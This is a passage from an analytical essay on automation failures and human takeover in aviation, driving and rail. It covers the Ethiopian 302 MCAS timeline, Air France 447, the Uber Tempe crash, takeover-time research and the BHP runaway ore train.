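| 05:40:00 | First MCAS movement: nine seconds, from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds, to 2.3 units |
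| 05:40:22 | Second movement. The captain interrupts it after about seven seconds and trims nose-up for nine, back to 2.3 units |
| 05:40:35 | The first officer suggests the cut-off switches and the captain agrees. The motor is off by about 05:40:38 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement, but the stabiliser stays still |
| 05:41:21 | Airspeed passes the 340-knot operating limit and a warning starts |
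| 05:41:47 | The first officer tries the hand wheel and, nine seconds later, says it is not working |
| 05:43:11 | With the motor restored, the crew tries the autopilot and trims nose-up in two short presses |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth movement: about five seconds, from 2.3 units to 1 |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end |

The first officer named the right switches 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, but the stabiliser was still far from its original position when the crew used them. The captain's nine seconds of trimming had undone MCAS's second movement but not its first, so the cut-off froze the stabiliser at 2.3 units, half its value before MCAS acted. About eleven more seconds of trimming at the same rate would have brought it back to 4.6, though less would have been enough because a faster aircraft needs less nose-up trim. The directive mentioned that pilots could relieve the column force with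 the electric trim before cutting it off, but did not make this a required step.

After the cut-off, the pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 lb (43 kg) to hold the nose up. They were meant to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel, which had worked for the Lion Air crew on 28 October. But the faster an aircraft flies, the harder the air presses on the stabiliser and the harder the wheel is to turn, especially while a pilot is pulling on the column. The engines were still near take-off power. The faulty sensor had also distorted the left side's speed readings, so the flight management computer stopped sending valid targets to the automatic throttle. The crew got no explicit alert about this, and the display kept showing "ARM" as the throttle's mode.

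The pilots could therefore have reduced thrust, a command every pilot knows, and it would have had more than two minutes to take effect. The overspeed warning was a signal to do so. But the captain's stick shaker and airspeed display indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, and a pilot who believes that does not reduce power. The right-hand instruments were correct. The left and right sides of a 737 have separate sensors and computers, and Barshi and colleagues point out that the crew have to work out which side has failed. These two pilots did not manage that while pulling hard on the control column, and probably few others would have.

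The crew's use of the restored motor is the hardest part of the case to judge. For ten seconds after 05:43:11 they again had a switch that could raise the nose, but they pressed it only briefly, for reasons not recorded in the voice transcript. MCAS then activated for the last time, and within seconds the aircraft was descending at more than 5,000 feet a minute. Pulling on the column could not stop the descent. EAIB gives the crew's force as up to 110 lb in one passage and 180 lb in another.

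Investigators disagree about how to describe this. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian report attributes the crash solely to Boeing and calls the dive "unrecoverable". The French and US agencies publicly criticised the report. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played a greater part in the sequence than the design. The timeline partly supports each side. Until 05:40:38 the crew had an effective command, knew it and had time to use it, so the event was still a surprise. In the last twenty seconds nothing would have helped. Between those two periods, the commands that might have worked were reducing thrust, which seemed wrong from the captain's own instruments, and using electric trim,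 which the procedure told the crew to leave off. That middle period is closer to loss of control than to a mistake, though the two short presses of the trim switches mean it is not a clear case.

### Nagoya, Qantas 72 and the A320

The China Airlines crash at Nagoya on 26 April 1994 belongs in the other category. The first officer of an Airbus A300 was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally moved the go-around lever, which tells the automation to abandon the landing and climb. The captain told him to cancel the mode, but it stayed on, and the crew then engaged the autopilot. The autopilot tilted the stabiliser to raise the nose while the first officer pushed the column forward to keep descending. In go-around mode on that aircraft, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot. The stabiliser went almost to its nose-up limit in under twenty seconds, and it stayed there after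 the autopilot was disconnected soon afterwards. An automatic safeguard then added full thrust, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people aboard, 264 died.

The crew at Nagoya could have disconnected the autopilot with a button on the control wheel that every airline pilot knows, and they had about half a minute to press it before the stabiliser's position became dangerous in itself. The accident was therefore a surprise that ended in a stall, rather than a loss of control over the autopilot. The design still deserves criticism, because a pilot who pushes against an autopilot clearly wants it to do something else. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard enough, but China Airlines had not yet installed it.

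The crew of Qantas flight 72 had almost no time to react on 7 October 2008. Their Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false readings, including brief spikes in the angle of attack. The flight control computers were programmed to ignore a spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get past this filter. The computers then accepted a false high angle and put the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not about to stall. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. It lost 690 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less severely. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts.

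No command worked in those first seconds, so the crew had lost control, though they soon regained it and landed safely. How to classify the second pitch-down depends on what the crew knew. They could have switched off the faulty unit, as Airbus later instructed crews to do, but they had no procedure at the time indicating that this would help.

A shorter event had far wider consequences. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without any pilot input. The movement lasted four to five seconds, after which the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, BEA, based on preliminary US data. It probably happened during a switchover between the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands into movements of the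 control surfaces. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

The pilots had sidesticks and knew how to use them, but four or five seconds is barely enough time to notice such a movement and act, and people had probably been thrown about before then. Judged by the harm, this was a brief loss of control, but the pilots did not need to correct the flight path because the automation recovered by itself. Investigators should therefore name the outcome they are asking about before applying the test, because the verdict depends on it.

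The cause has not been settled. Airbus identified the ELAC software as a possible contributor and said that intense solar radiation could corrupt the data the computers use. Passengers who have sued the airline and Airbus dispute this. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their lawyers' point that the French experts mentioned a switchover and not radiation. Both explanations may be right, since corrupted data could have set off a switchover, but the NTSB has not published a finding on that.

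### Degree and hindsight

Surprise and loss of control differ by degree, so critics can fairly object to a test that labels each case as one or the other. An operator may have drilled a command last month or only read about it once, and may give it a full minute early or half a second late. Ethiopian 302 went from surprise to loss of control in under four minutes, and the change did not happen at any single moment.

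An investigator can address much of this by reporting stretches of time and margins instead of one verdict on the whole flight. "The crew needed about eleven more seconds of trimming" is more useful than "surprise" or "loss of control". The margin also affects the remedy. When operators had half a minute and a familiar button, as at Nagoya, training and a clearer display are reasonable answers. On Qantas 72 the captain reacted at once and the aircraft did not respond, so training would not have prevented the first fall. People will still disagree about borderline cases, but most events that alarm operators, such as the stored cruise speed that surprised Degani on his exit ramp, are not borderline.

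The other complaint is that, in hindsight, one can always find a command that would have worked. Nobody in that cockpit could have calculated the eleven seconds, for example, and they count against the crew only because pilots learn to trim until the column force is gone. A fair test should therefore limit which commands count. The command should appear in the operator's training, manual or displays from before the event. The signs that it was needed should have been present at the time, and contrary signs should count too, which is why reducing thrust on Ethiopian 302 is a weaker argument than it first appears. Where possible, pilots who do not know the ending should also face the same situation in a simulator, at its real pace. EAIB's investigation included simulator and test-rig work on the forces at the column and trim wheel, which bears on whether the crew could have used the hand wheel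 at all.

The Lion Air flight of 28 October is the closest thing to such an experiment, because its crew met the same fault without the benefit of hindsight. They found the cut-off switches, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit, and the other two crews that met this fault lost their aircraft. Their success therefore does not show that every crew should be expected to find the switches.

Hindsight can also work in the crew's favour, because a dive looks inevitable once the aircraft has crashed. Ethiopian 302 was unrecoverable in its last twenty seconds, but not in the minute when the first officer suggested using the stabiliser trim cutout switches.

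### Pilot, airline and manufacturer

The same accident can be a loss of control for one party and an avoidable mistake for another, because they have different commands, knowledge and amounts of time. The table applies the three questions to Ethiopian 302. Boeing decided which commands the operators would have, though it was not an operator itself.

| Party | Commands available | Knowledge | Time |
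|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Thumb switches, cut-off switches, hand wheel, thrust | The November directive; their own conflicting instruments | 3 minutes 44 seconds from the first MCAS movement |
| Ethiopian Airlines | More simulator practice; keeping the MAX on the ground | The directive and news of the Lion Air crash | About four months |
| Boeing | Changing the software; using both sensors; correcting a missing alert | The design itself and the Lion Air data | 132 days after the Lion Air crash, and years of design work before it |

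Boeing intended every MAX to display the message "AOA DISAGREE" when its two angle-of-attack vanes differed by 10 degrees for 10 seconds. In 2017 the company discovered that the software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had done. Boeing judged that this did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. Ethiopian Airlines had not bought the option, so the message never appeared on flight 302, though the vanes differed by more than 49 degrees, and the crew could not switch it on. The message would have alerted them to the sensor problem within seconds. It might not have saved the aircraft, because the procedure for the alert at the time warned pilots of possible speed and height errors but gave them no action to take.

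The answer is least certain for the airline. A manual revision informs pilots, but according to the records in EAIB's report, the captain's MAX training consisted of a computer-based course in July 2018 and simulator checks that September and October, all before the directive. An airline could have trained its crews for the new failure in a simulator. Whether it should have thought of that depends on how clearly Boeing and the regulator had described the danger, which they had presented as one that an existing procedure already covered.

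The most important command Lion Air could have given was to keep the aircraft on the ground overnight, and there was time to give it. Whether the airline knew enough to do so depended on the log entry by the previous crew. Those pilots had handled the fault well and kept control in the air, but their log entry contributed to the loss the next day. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. They held that Boeing set the events in motion but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

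Between flights, manufacturers can give pilots new information or change the machine itself. After the Lion Air crash, the immediate remedy was new text in the flight manual, which told pilots more but still left MCAS able to act on one sensor. After the JetBlue event, Airbus alerted airlines to the ELAC problem on 28 November 2025, 29 days later, and European and US regulators made corrective action compulsory the same day. The European order covered the whole A320 family and required airlines to fit "serviceable" ELACs, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. The regulator's worst case was an elevator movement that no pilot had commanded. The machine itself was changed faster after the JetBlue event, which caused 22 minor injuries, than after the 2018 Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people, and the change did not require pilots to learn a new procedure.

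## Handing control back to a person in time

The 737 MAX crews were flying by hand when MCAS first moved the stabiliser. More often, an automated system is already in control, and a person has to take over when it reaches its limits. This takeover is the last safeguard in many automated cars, airliners and power stations. It fails if the person has stopped paying attention, does not understand what has gone wrong, or no longer has the skill to correct it.

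### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation encourages all three failures. She wrote mainly about process plants, where one person may watch over many control loops. Designers automate partly because they regard people as unreliable, but they can't automate everything. They leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

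Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again, and when the process swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged a correction. They also take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

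Taking over also requires knowing how the process behaves and what state it is in. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they recall what they use often. Bainbridge feared that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She also noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person who has to take over at once has no time to do this.

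Experiments on vigilance have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

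Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

Evidence for the loss of skill is weaker than her argument suggests. As de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022), proving it would take a long study in which one group stopped using automation and another kept using it, and few people would agree to that. In a 1950s laboratory experiment, people who had practised keeping a model aeroplane level came back one to two years later and, for the first 15 minutes, did worse than at the end of their practice. Other research found that people keep this kind of tracking skill fairly well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner. A pilot may therefore still be able to handle the controls but not remember the right checklist.

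Automation sometimes makes people more aware. De Winter and colleagues cite studies in which drivers of automated cars who had a reason to stay attentive noticed more of their surroundings, probably because they had less to do.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" when the control loop cannot complete a cycle without them, as when a driver steers by hand. A person "on the loop", a phrase common in debates about autonomous weapons, watches a loop that runs by itself and can step in. In these terms, Bainbridge's paradox is that people on the loop are expected to step in and do a task that only people in the loop can do well.

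At Level 2 of driving automation, the driver must supervise the car throughout, while a Level 3 user may stop supervising until the car signals them to take over. The length of the warning therefore matters most at Level 3.

### The time budget

A takeover succeeds only if there is time for four things:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the machine to respond < time to harm

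Suppose an automated car travelling at 100 km/h detects a stationary lorry in its lane. Seven seconds before it would hit the lorry, at a distance of 194 metres, it asks the driver to take over. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 48 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. That leaves the driver 5.3 seconds to notice the request, understand it and press the brake. The table gives the result for other warning times and for drivers who take 2.7 and 6 seconds to brake.

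| Warning | Distance to the lorry | Time left for the driver | Driver brakes after 2.7 s | Driver brakes after 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 83 m | 1.3 s | Hits it at 92 km/h | Hits it at 100 km/h |
| 5 s | 139 m | 3.3 s | Stops 15 m short | Hits it at 100 km/h |
| 7 s | 194 m | 5.3 s | Stops 71 m short | Hits it at 65 km/h |
| 10 s | 278 m | 8.3 s | Stops 154 m short | Stops 63 m short |

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a recent review, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the literature. The mean in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, drivers were quicker, with means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, possibly because manufacturers' test drivers expect trouble. The review found no agreed figure that fits all situations. An earlier meta-analysis of 129 studies, summarised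 in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, also found that results vary strongly.

The review attributes some of the variation in takeover time to the driver's age, how urgent the situation is, traffic density, and whether the request comes as a sound, a light or a vibration. Side tasks also generally lengthen the takeover, according to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, though two people doing the same task may differ. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts these tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Sending an email occupies the eyes, hands and mind, and the driver must also put the phone down to take over.

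Drivers who take over quickly may not take over well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning, but most safely and with least strain with seven. Another study found the best overall reactions at six seconds, and a third found that drivers best understood their surroundings with 16 to 30 seconds. A meta-analysis of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis, reported by the Greek road safety observatory NRSO, found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering and less steady lane-keeping. Many studies measure takeover time only until the driver first touches the controls, which a frightened driver can do before working out what is wrong. These measurements may therefore leave out the time drivers need to understand the situation, which the warning time has to include.

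Some cars on the road give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars when the automatic steering reached its limits and the car left its lane. One car asked the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it crossed the line, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request and then needed the average 2.72 seconds to take over would have been out of the lane for more than two seconds. The paper treats 2.72 seconds as the minimum a driver needs, but it is an average, and a safety margin has to cover slower drivers too.

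### Tempe, 2018: six seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, was running Uber's experimental driving software while a test driver at the wheel supervised. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded as the car approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

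| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
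| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer round; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change recorded | The test driver took the steering wheel |

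The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving sideways. It assumed that she was either standing still or would follow the lane as a car or bicycle would.

Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid braking violently for false alarms. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or more abruptly than a set limit. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the test driver took over, but it did not alert the driver. After that second, the software braked hard only if this could prevent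 the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Braking at a constant 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 18 mph, ignoring the time that brakes take to build up force.

The XC90 also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

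The test driver was therefore the only safeguard. A camera in the car showed that she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for five seconds, starting six seconds before impact. Her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

The NTSB calculated how long an attentive driver would have had to react. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and 243 feet (74 metres) before impact, with the woman in view. Full braking would have stopped it in 2.1 seconds, so by the NTSB's calculation the driver had 1.9 seconds after the bend, or 3.5 seconds after the software first detected her, to see her and start braking. These figures slightly understate the time available, because a car covers less ground each second while braking than at constant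 speed. The car needed about 22 metres to stop, which leaves about 2.6 seconds after the bend.

Either way, the time available after the bend was slightly below the average takeover time in the studies. It was probably enough for someone watching the road with hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, as Uber required, but the test driver had only about one second. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

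By the three questions used for the 737 MAX, this was human error rather than loss of control, since the brake worked, the test driver knew how to use it, and she would have had time if she had been watching. But Bainbridge's argument implies that such a lapse was likely. She had completed that route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded its test drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors.

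### Air France 447: minutes, and still not enough

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The Airbus A330 was at 35,000 feet at night, in light turbulence at the top of a cloud layer, and the captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed, and then the automatic throttle disconnected too. The flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

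According to the BEA, which investigated the crash, the aircraft then rolled to the right. The co-pilot who was flying corrected the roll with large control movements and also raised the nose. His colleague noticed that they had lost the speed readings, then read out fault messages, none of which named the problem. He saw that they were climbing and asked several times for the flying pilot to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose a little but kept climbing, and the aircraft lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and he responded with full thrust and more nose-up input. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

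The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling. The stall warning stopped seconds later, because the computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so lowering the nose, which was the correct action, seemed to set it off. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone aboard.

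The crew had plenty of time compared with Tempe. They noticed the disconnection at once, and the controls moved as they commanded. The false speed reading lasted only 29 seconds on the captain's side and at most 61 on the co-pilot's. They could have held a steady pitch and thrust until the readings recovered, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed advises. But they needed more time than they had to understand what was happening. The left-seat pilot tried to diagnose the failure and called for the captain, while an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

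The BEA found that the co-pilots had never practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. In a training session months earlier, they had encountered the fault without the many messages that appeared on the night of the accident. The emergency manoeuvre for the fault was not an obvious choice either, since crews in the earlier cases of lost speed readings in cruise that the BEA studied had also tended not to use it.

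For at least the first minute, the pilots could still have lowered the nose, which pilots learn to do in their first hours of training. Strictly, the event was therefore an automation surprise that the crew mishandled. That verdict is harder to accept given the BEA's conclusion that the warning design and airline training did not produce the expected response in any "acceptable reliable way". The industry had assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, but these pilots had little chance of diagnosing it without a steady flight path. Air France had begun replacing the probes with a newer model and had modified its first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident.

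### Driver assistance and driver monitoring

The owner of a Level 2 car has the same job as the Uber test driver, with less training. Tesla's Autopilot, which combines lane centring and cruise control, is a Level 2 system. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation were among the probable causes of two crashes of Teslas using Autopilot, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers for better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention and to alert those who were not.

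In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all that it had sold there, to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to drivers through a software update. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation that had led to the recall, after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to have played a part. The same month it opened another investigation into whether the update was adequate. Two later investigations concerned the driving software itself. In October 2024 NHTSA began to examine how Full Self-Driving (Supervised) performs in glare, fog and dust, and in October 2025 it began to investigate reports that cars using the system had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road.

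Monitoring systems may measure the force of the driver's hands on the wheel or track the eyes with a camera. Hands are a weak sign of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel and watch a film. A camera would have given a better warning in Tempe, mainly before the test driver's last glance away from the road. In the last three minutes or so before the crash, seven of her glances lasted at least three seconds, so a system that responded to three seconds of looking away would have alerted her, or her supervisors, several times. On the last glance, the alert would have come three seconds before impact, leaving her less than two seconds to start braking.

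After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sent an alert to the person in the vehicle and a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said that this, together with a second person in the car, "begins to address" the problem. The NTSB had no measurements of how much the cameras improved takeovers, and NHTSA's decision to open an inquiry into the Autopilot update suggests it was not obvious that stronger warnings were enough. Researchers also disagree about how partial automation affects drivers. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies had produced mixed findings.

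Even good monitoring mainly helps with the first part of the time budget. The pilots of Air France 447 were awake and looking at their instruments, so a camera tracking their eyes would have detected little wrong.

### Sharing control or trading it

An alternative is never to hand control over completely. Engineers call it traded control when person and machine take turns at a task, and shared control when they do it together. For cars, de Winter and colleagues discuss haptic shared control, in which the steering wheel pushes gently towards the software's planned path and the driver can feel it and push back. Some cars already have a basic version for lane keeping.

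Supporters of shared control, in which the driver and the machine steer together, say that it keeps the driver involved and able to catch the machine's errors as it reaches its limits. The driver's hands are already on the wheel, which saves time, and a push in the wrong direction warns the driver that something is wrong. Critics reply that shared control performs only slightly better than ordinary driving and gives up most of the convenience of automation, since a driver who has to keep steering can't do anything else. One researcher argues that traded control offers more for road safety. It includes automatic emergency braking, in which control passes from the person to the machine in the last second or two, when people are slowest to respond.

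After debating the question for ten years, the researchers settled on a compromise. They think traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. This is reasonable, because a machine can often give a long warning on a quiet motorway, while a hazard on a busy street may leave only two or three seconds. But the evidence is slight, as only a few studies have compared the two approaches directly.

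### When a person should not count as a safeguard

Bainbridge wrote that if a process can be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. If there is less time, well-practised responses may gain some time, provided that operators rehearse them often in a realistic simulator. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, she concluded, the process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued that the process should not be built.

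By that rule, Uber should not have relied on its test driver during the second in which the software withheld braking. She was the main countermeasure for emergencies, but when the software recognised one, she had 1.2 seconds to respond and received no alert. The same calculation applies to a remote helper for a driverless car, with network delay added.

People do catch failures that nobody planned for. In 2005, two train operators near Rosslyn stopped short of a train that the control system no longer detected, and in Tempe, an attentive driver would probably have stopped in time. Bainbridge also accepted that written procedures can't cover every possibility and that operators have to fill the gaps. Removing people because they sometimes fail would lose that protection.

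A designer can keep a human supervisor but leave them out of the safety calculation. The designer would then have to show that the machine is acceptably safe with nobody watching, and any error the person caught would be extra protection. A developer testing unfinished software on public roads could hardly meet this standard, since the purpose of the test is to find errors. The NTSB accepted that experimental software will fail and asked for several layers of protection. Uber had removed two of them, the Volvo's automatic braking and the second operator, and relied more heavily on the remaining operator.

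Another option is to give partial credit for drivers' ability to catch failures, but that credit has to be based on how people behave in practice. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less well when the automation seldom fails, so a detection rate measured on an early, unreliable version will overstate how well drivers detect failures in a later one. A developer would have to measure the rate again as the software improves, with drivers who do not know they are being tested.

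When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software drove, and two people sat in each car. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could brake hard to soften a collision it could not prevent. Uber also phased out the one-second delay before emergency braking.

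## Bringing a vehicle to a safe stop when commands fail

A vehicle that gets no commands and has nobody aboard to take over must end its journey by itself without causing harm. Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition it should end in, which differs for each kind of vehicle.

A train is safe when it stands still on a stretch of track that no other train will enter. On level ground, the brakes are needed mainly to stop the train. On a slope, they must also hold it in place, perhaps for hours and without power.

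Where a car stops also matters. The industry's usual term for the safe state a car should reach is "minimal risk condition". The British standards body BSI first defined it in January 2020 as the state with the least likelihood of a collision when the car cannot complete a trip, then changed this in June to a "stable, stopped condition" that the car reaches to reduce the risk of a crash (*Minimal risk condition*, 2020). The newer wording is easier to check, but a car can be stable and stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night.

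The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) pointed out a related ambiguity in SAE's J3016 standard. The standard defines the minimal risk condition as whatever state the driving system can reach, given its own limits. But people also use the term, even in parts of the standard, for the state the system should reach, given the road and the car's mechanical condition. Suppose a car has working brakes and steering and an empty hard shoulder beside it, but its software can only stop in lane. Stopping in lane then meets the first definition but not the second. The second is more useful for judging an incident, because the first requires less of a weaker system.

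An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, because its wings must move through the air to produce lift. If an airliner loses all thrust at 35,000 feet (10,700 metres) and glides 15 metres forward for every metre it descends, it can travel about 160 km, and the crew must reach a runway within that distance. Any fallback for an aircraft therefore has to keep it flying under control until it can land.

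Operators of small drones can also sacrifice the aircraft. In a U.S. Air Force procedure for the Shadow surveillance drone, the aircraft waits 15 seconds after losing its link, then flies to a chosen holding point and circles there. If the link has not returned after an hour, the drone stops its engine and opens a parachute. The parachute system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground, so the drone must stay within that range.

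### What a stop depends on

In a fallback manoeuvre, the vehicle drives or flies itself to a safe state. This depends on more of the vehicle than any other means of stopping, because it needs working sensors, software, steering and power, as well as a correct estimate of the situation. But it lets the vehicle choose where to stop.

The fail-safe brakes on trains and many lorries come on when air pressure is lost. On a conventional train, air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes off. When the pressure drops, a valve on each wagon lets air from the wagon's own tank push the brakes on. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, so a broken pipe also applies the brakes. In many lorries' parking brakes, air pressure holds back a strong spring. These brakes stop the vehicle wherever it is, even in a tunnel.

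Other devices brake the vehicle unless a person keeps doing something, such as holding down a pedal. Modern locomotives often have a vigilance control, which sounds an alarm if the driver is inactive for too long and then applies the brakes. It can stop the train if the driver collapses or falls asleep, but only if the brakes work.

People can stop a vehicle from outside without relying on any of its own systems, as when police near Glasgow let an electric car run into the back of their van. An emergency stop in a factory can cut the power to a machine, but stopping a heavy vehicle from outside also means absorbing its momentum, which usually causes damage.

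### The BHP ore train, 2018

At 03:38 on 5 November 2018, a loaded train belonging to the mining company BHP was heading downhill towards Port Hedland in Western Australia when an electrical connector between two ore cars came apart. The train was 2,860 metres long and weighed about 42,500 tonnes, with four locomotives, 268 ore cars and one driver, according to the official Australian report, the ATSB's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022).

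The ore cars had air brakes that could be controlled through the conventional air pipe or electronically, by a cable that carried the driver's commands to a brake control unit on each car. The electronic system brakes all the cars at once, so the train stops in a shorter distance, and the air pipe stays full to keep the tanks charged. BHP kept the conventional system as a backup.

The loose connector cut off power and signals to most of the train. The control units there detected the loss, switched to batteries and applied full emergency braking, and the train stopped at about 03:40. But after an hour without power or a signal from the lead locomotive, a timer shut each unit down and left the brakes to the conventional system. The timer followed an Association of American Railroads standard and was meant to save the batteries of parked or disconnected cars. The batteries could have lasted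 much longer, since in BHP's earlier trials units without outside power began to drop out only after about 11 hours.

Whether a car's brakes held after the hour therefore depended on the air pipe:

| Air pipe | Control unit braking | Control unit shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Brakes on | Brakes on |
| Full | Brakes on | Brakes off |

The driver could empty the pipe by moving the brake handle to its emergency position. BHP's procedure required this, but the handle stayed where it had been before the emergency.

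At about 03:50 the controller told the driver to secure the train with handbrakes, because the track there falls by 1.5%. Offered the choice of starting at once or waiting in the cab for a maintenance gang, the driver chose to start and left the cab at 03:53. In the first of the radio calls, which took place every ten minutes, the driver reported finding the loose connector, then carried on with the handbrakes, as the procedure required. The gang arrived at 04:22 to work forwards from the rear of the train, but by mistake began applying handbrakes to an empty train on the next track.

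The timers ran out at 04:38. The driver, who had put handbrakes on more than 100 of the cars, heard air escaping and saw the train lurch forward. The driver slipped on the ballast while trying to warn the gang and knocked the radio off its channel. Train control first heard from the driver of the empty train, who reported at 04:44 that the loaded one had passed at about 50 km/h. The runaway train's driver reached train control two minutes later.

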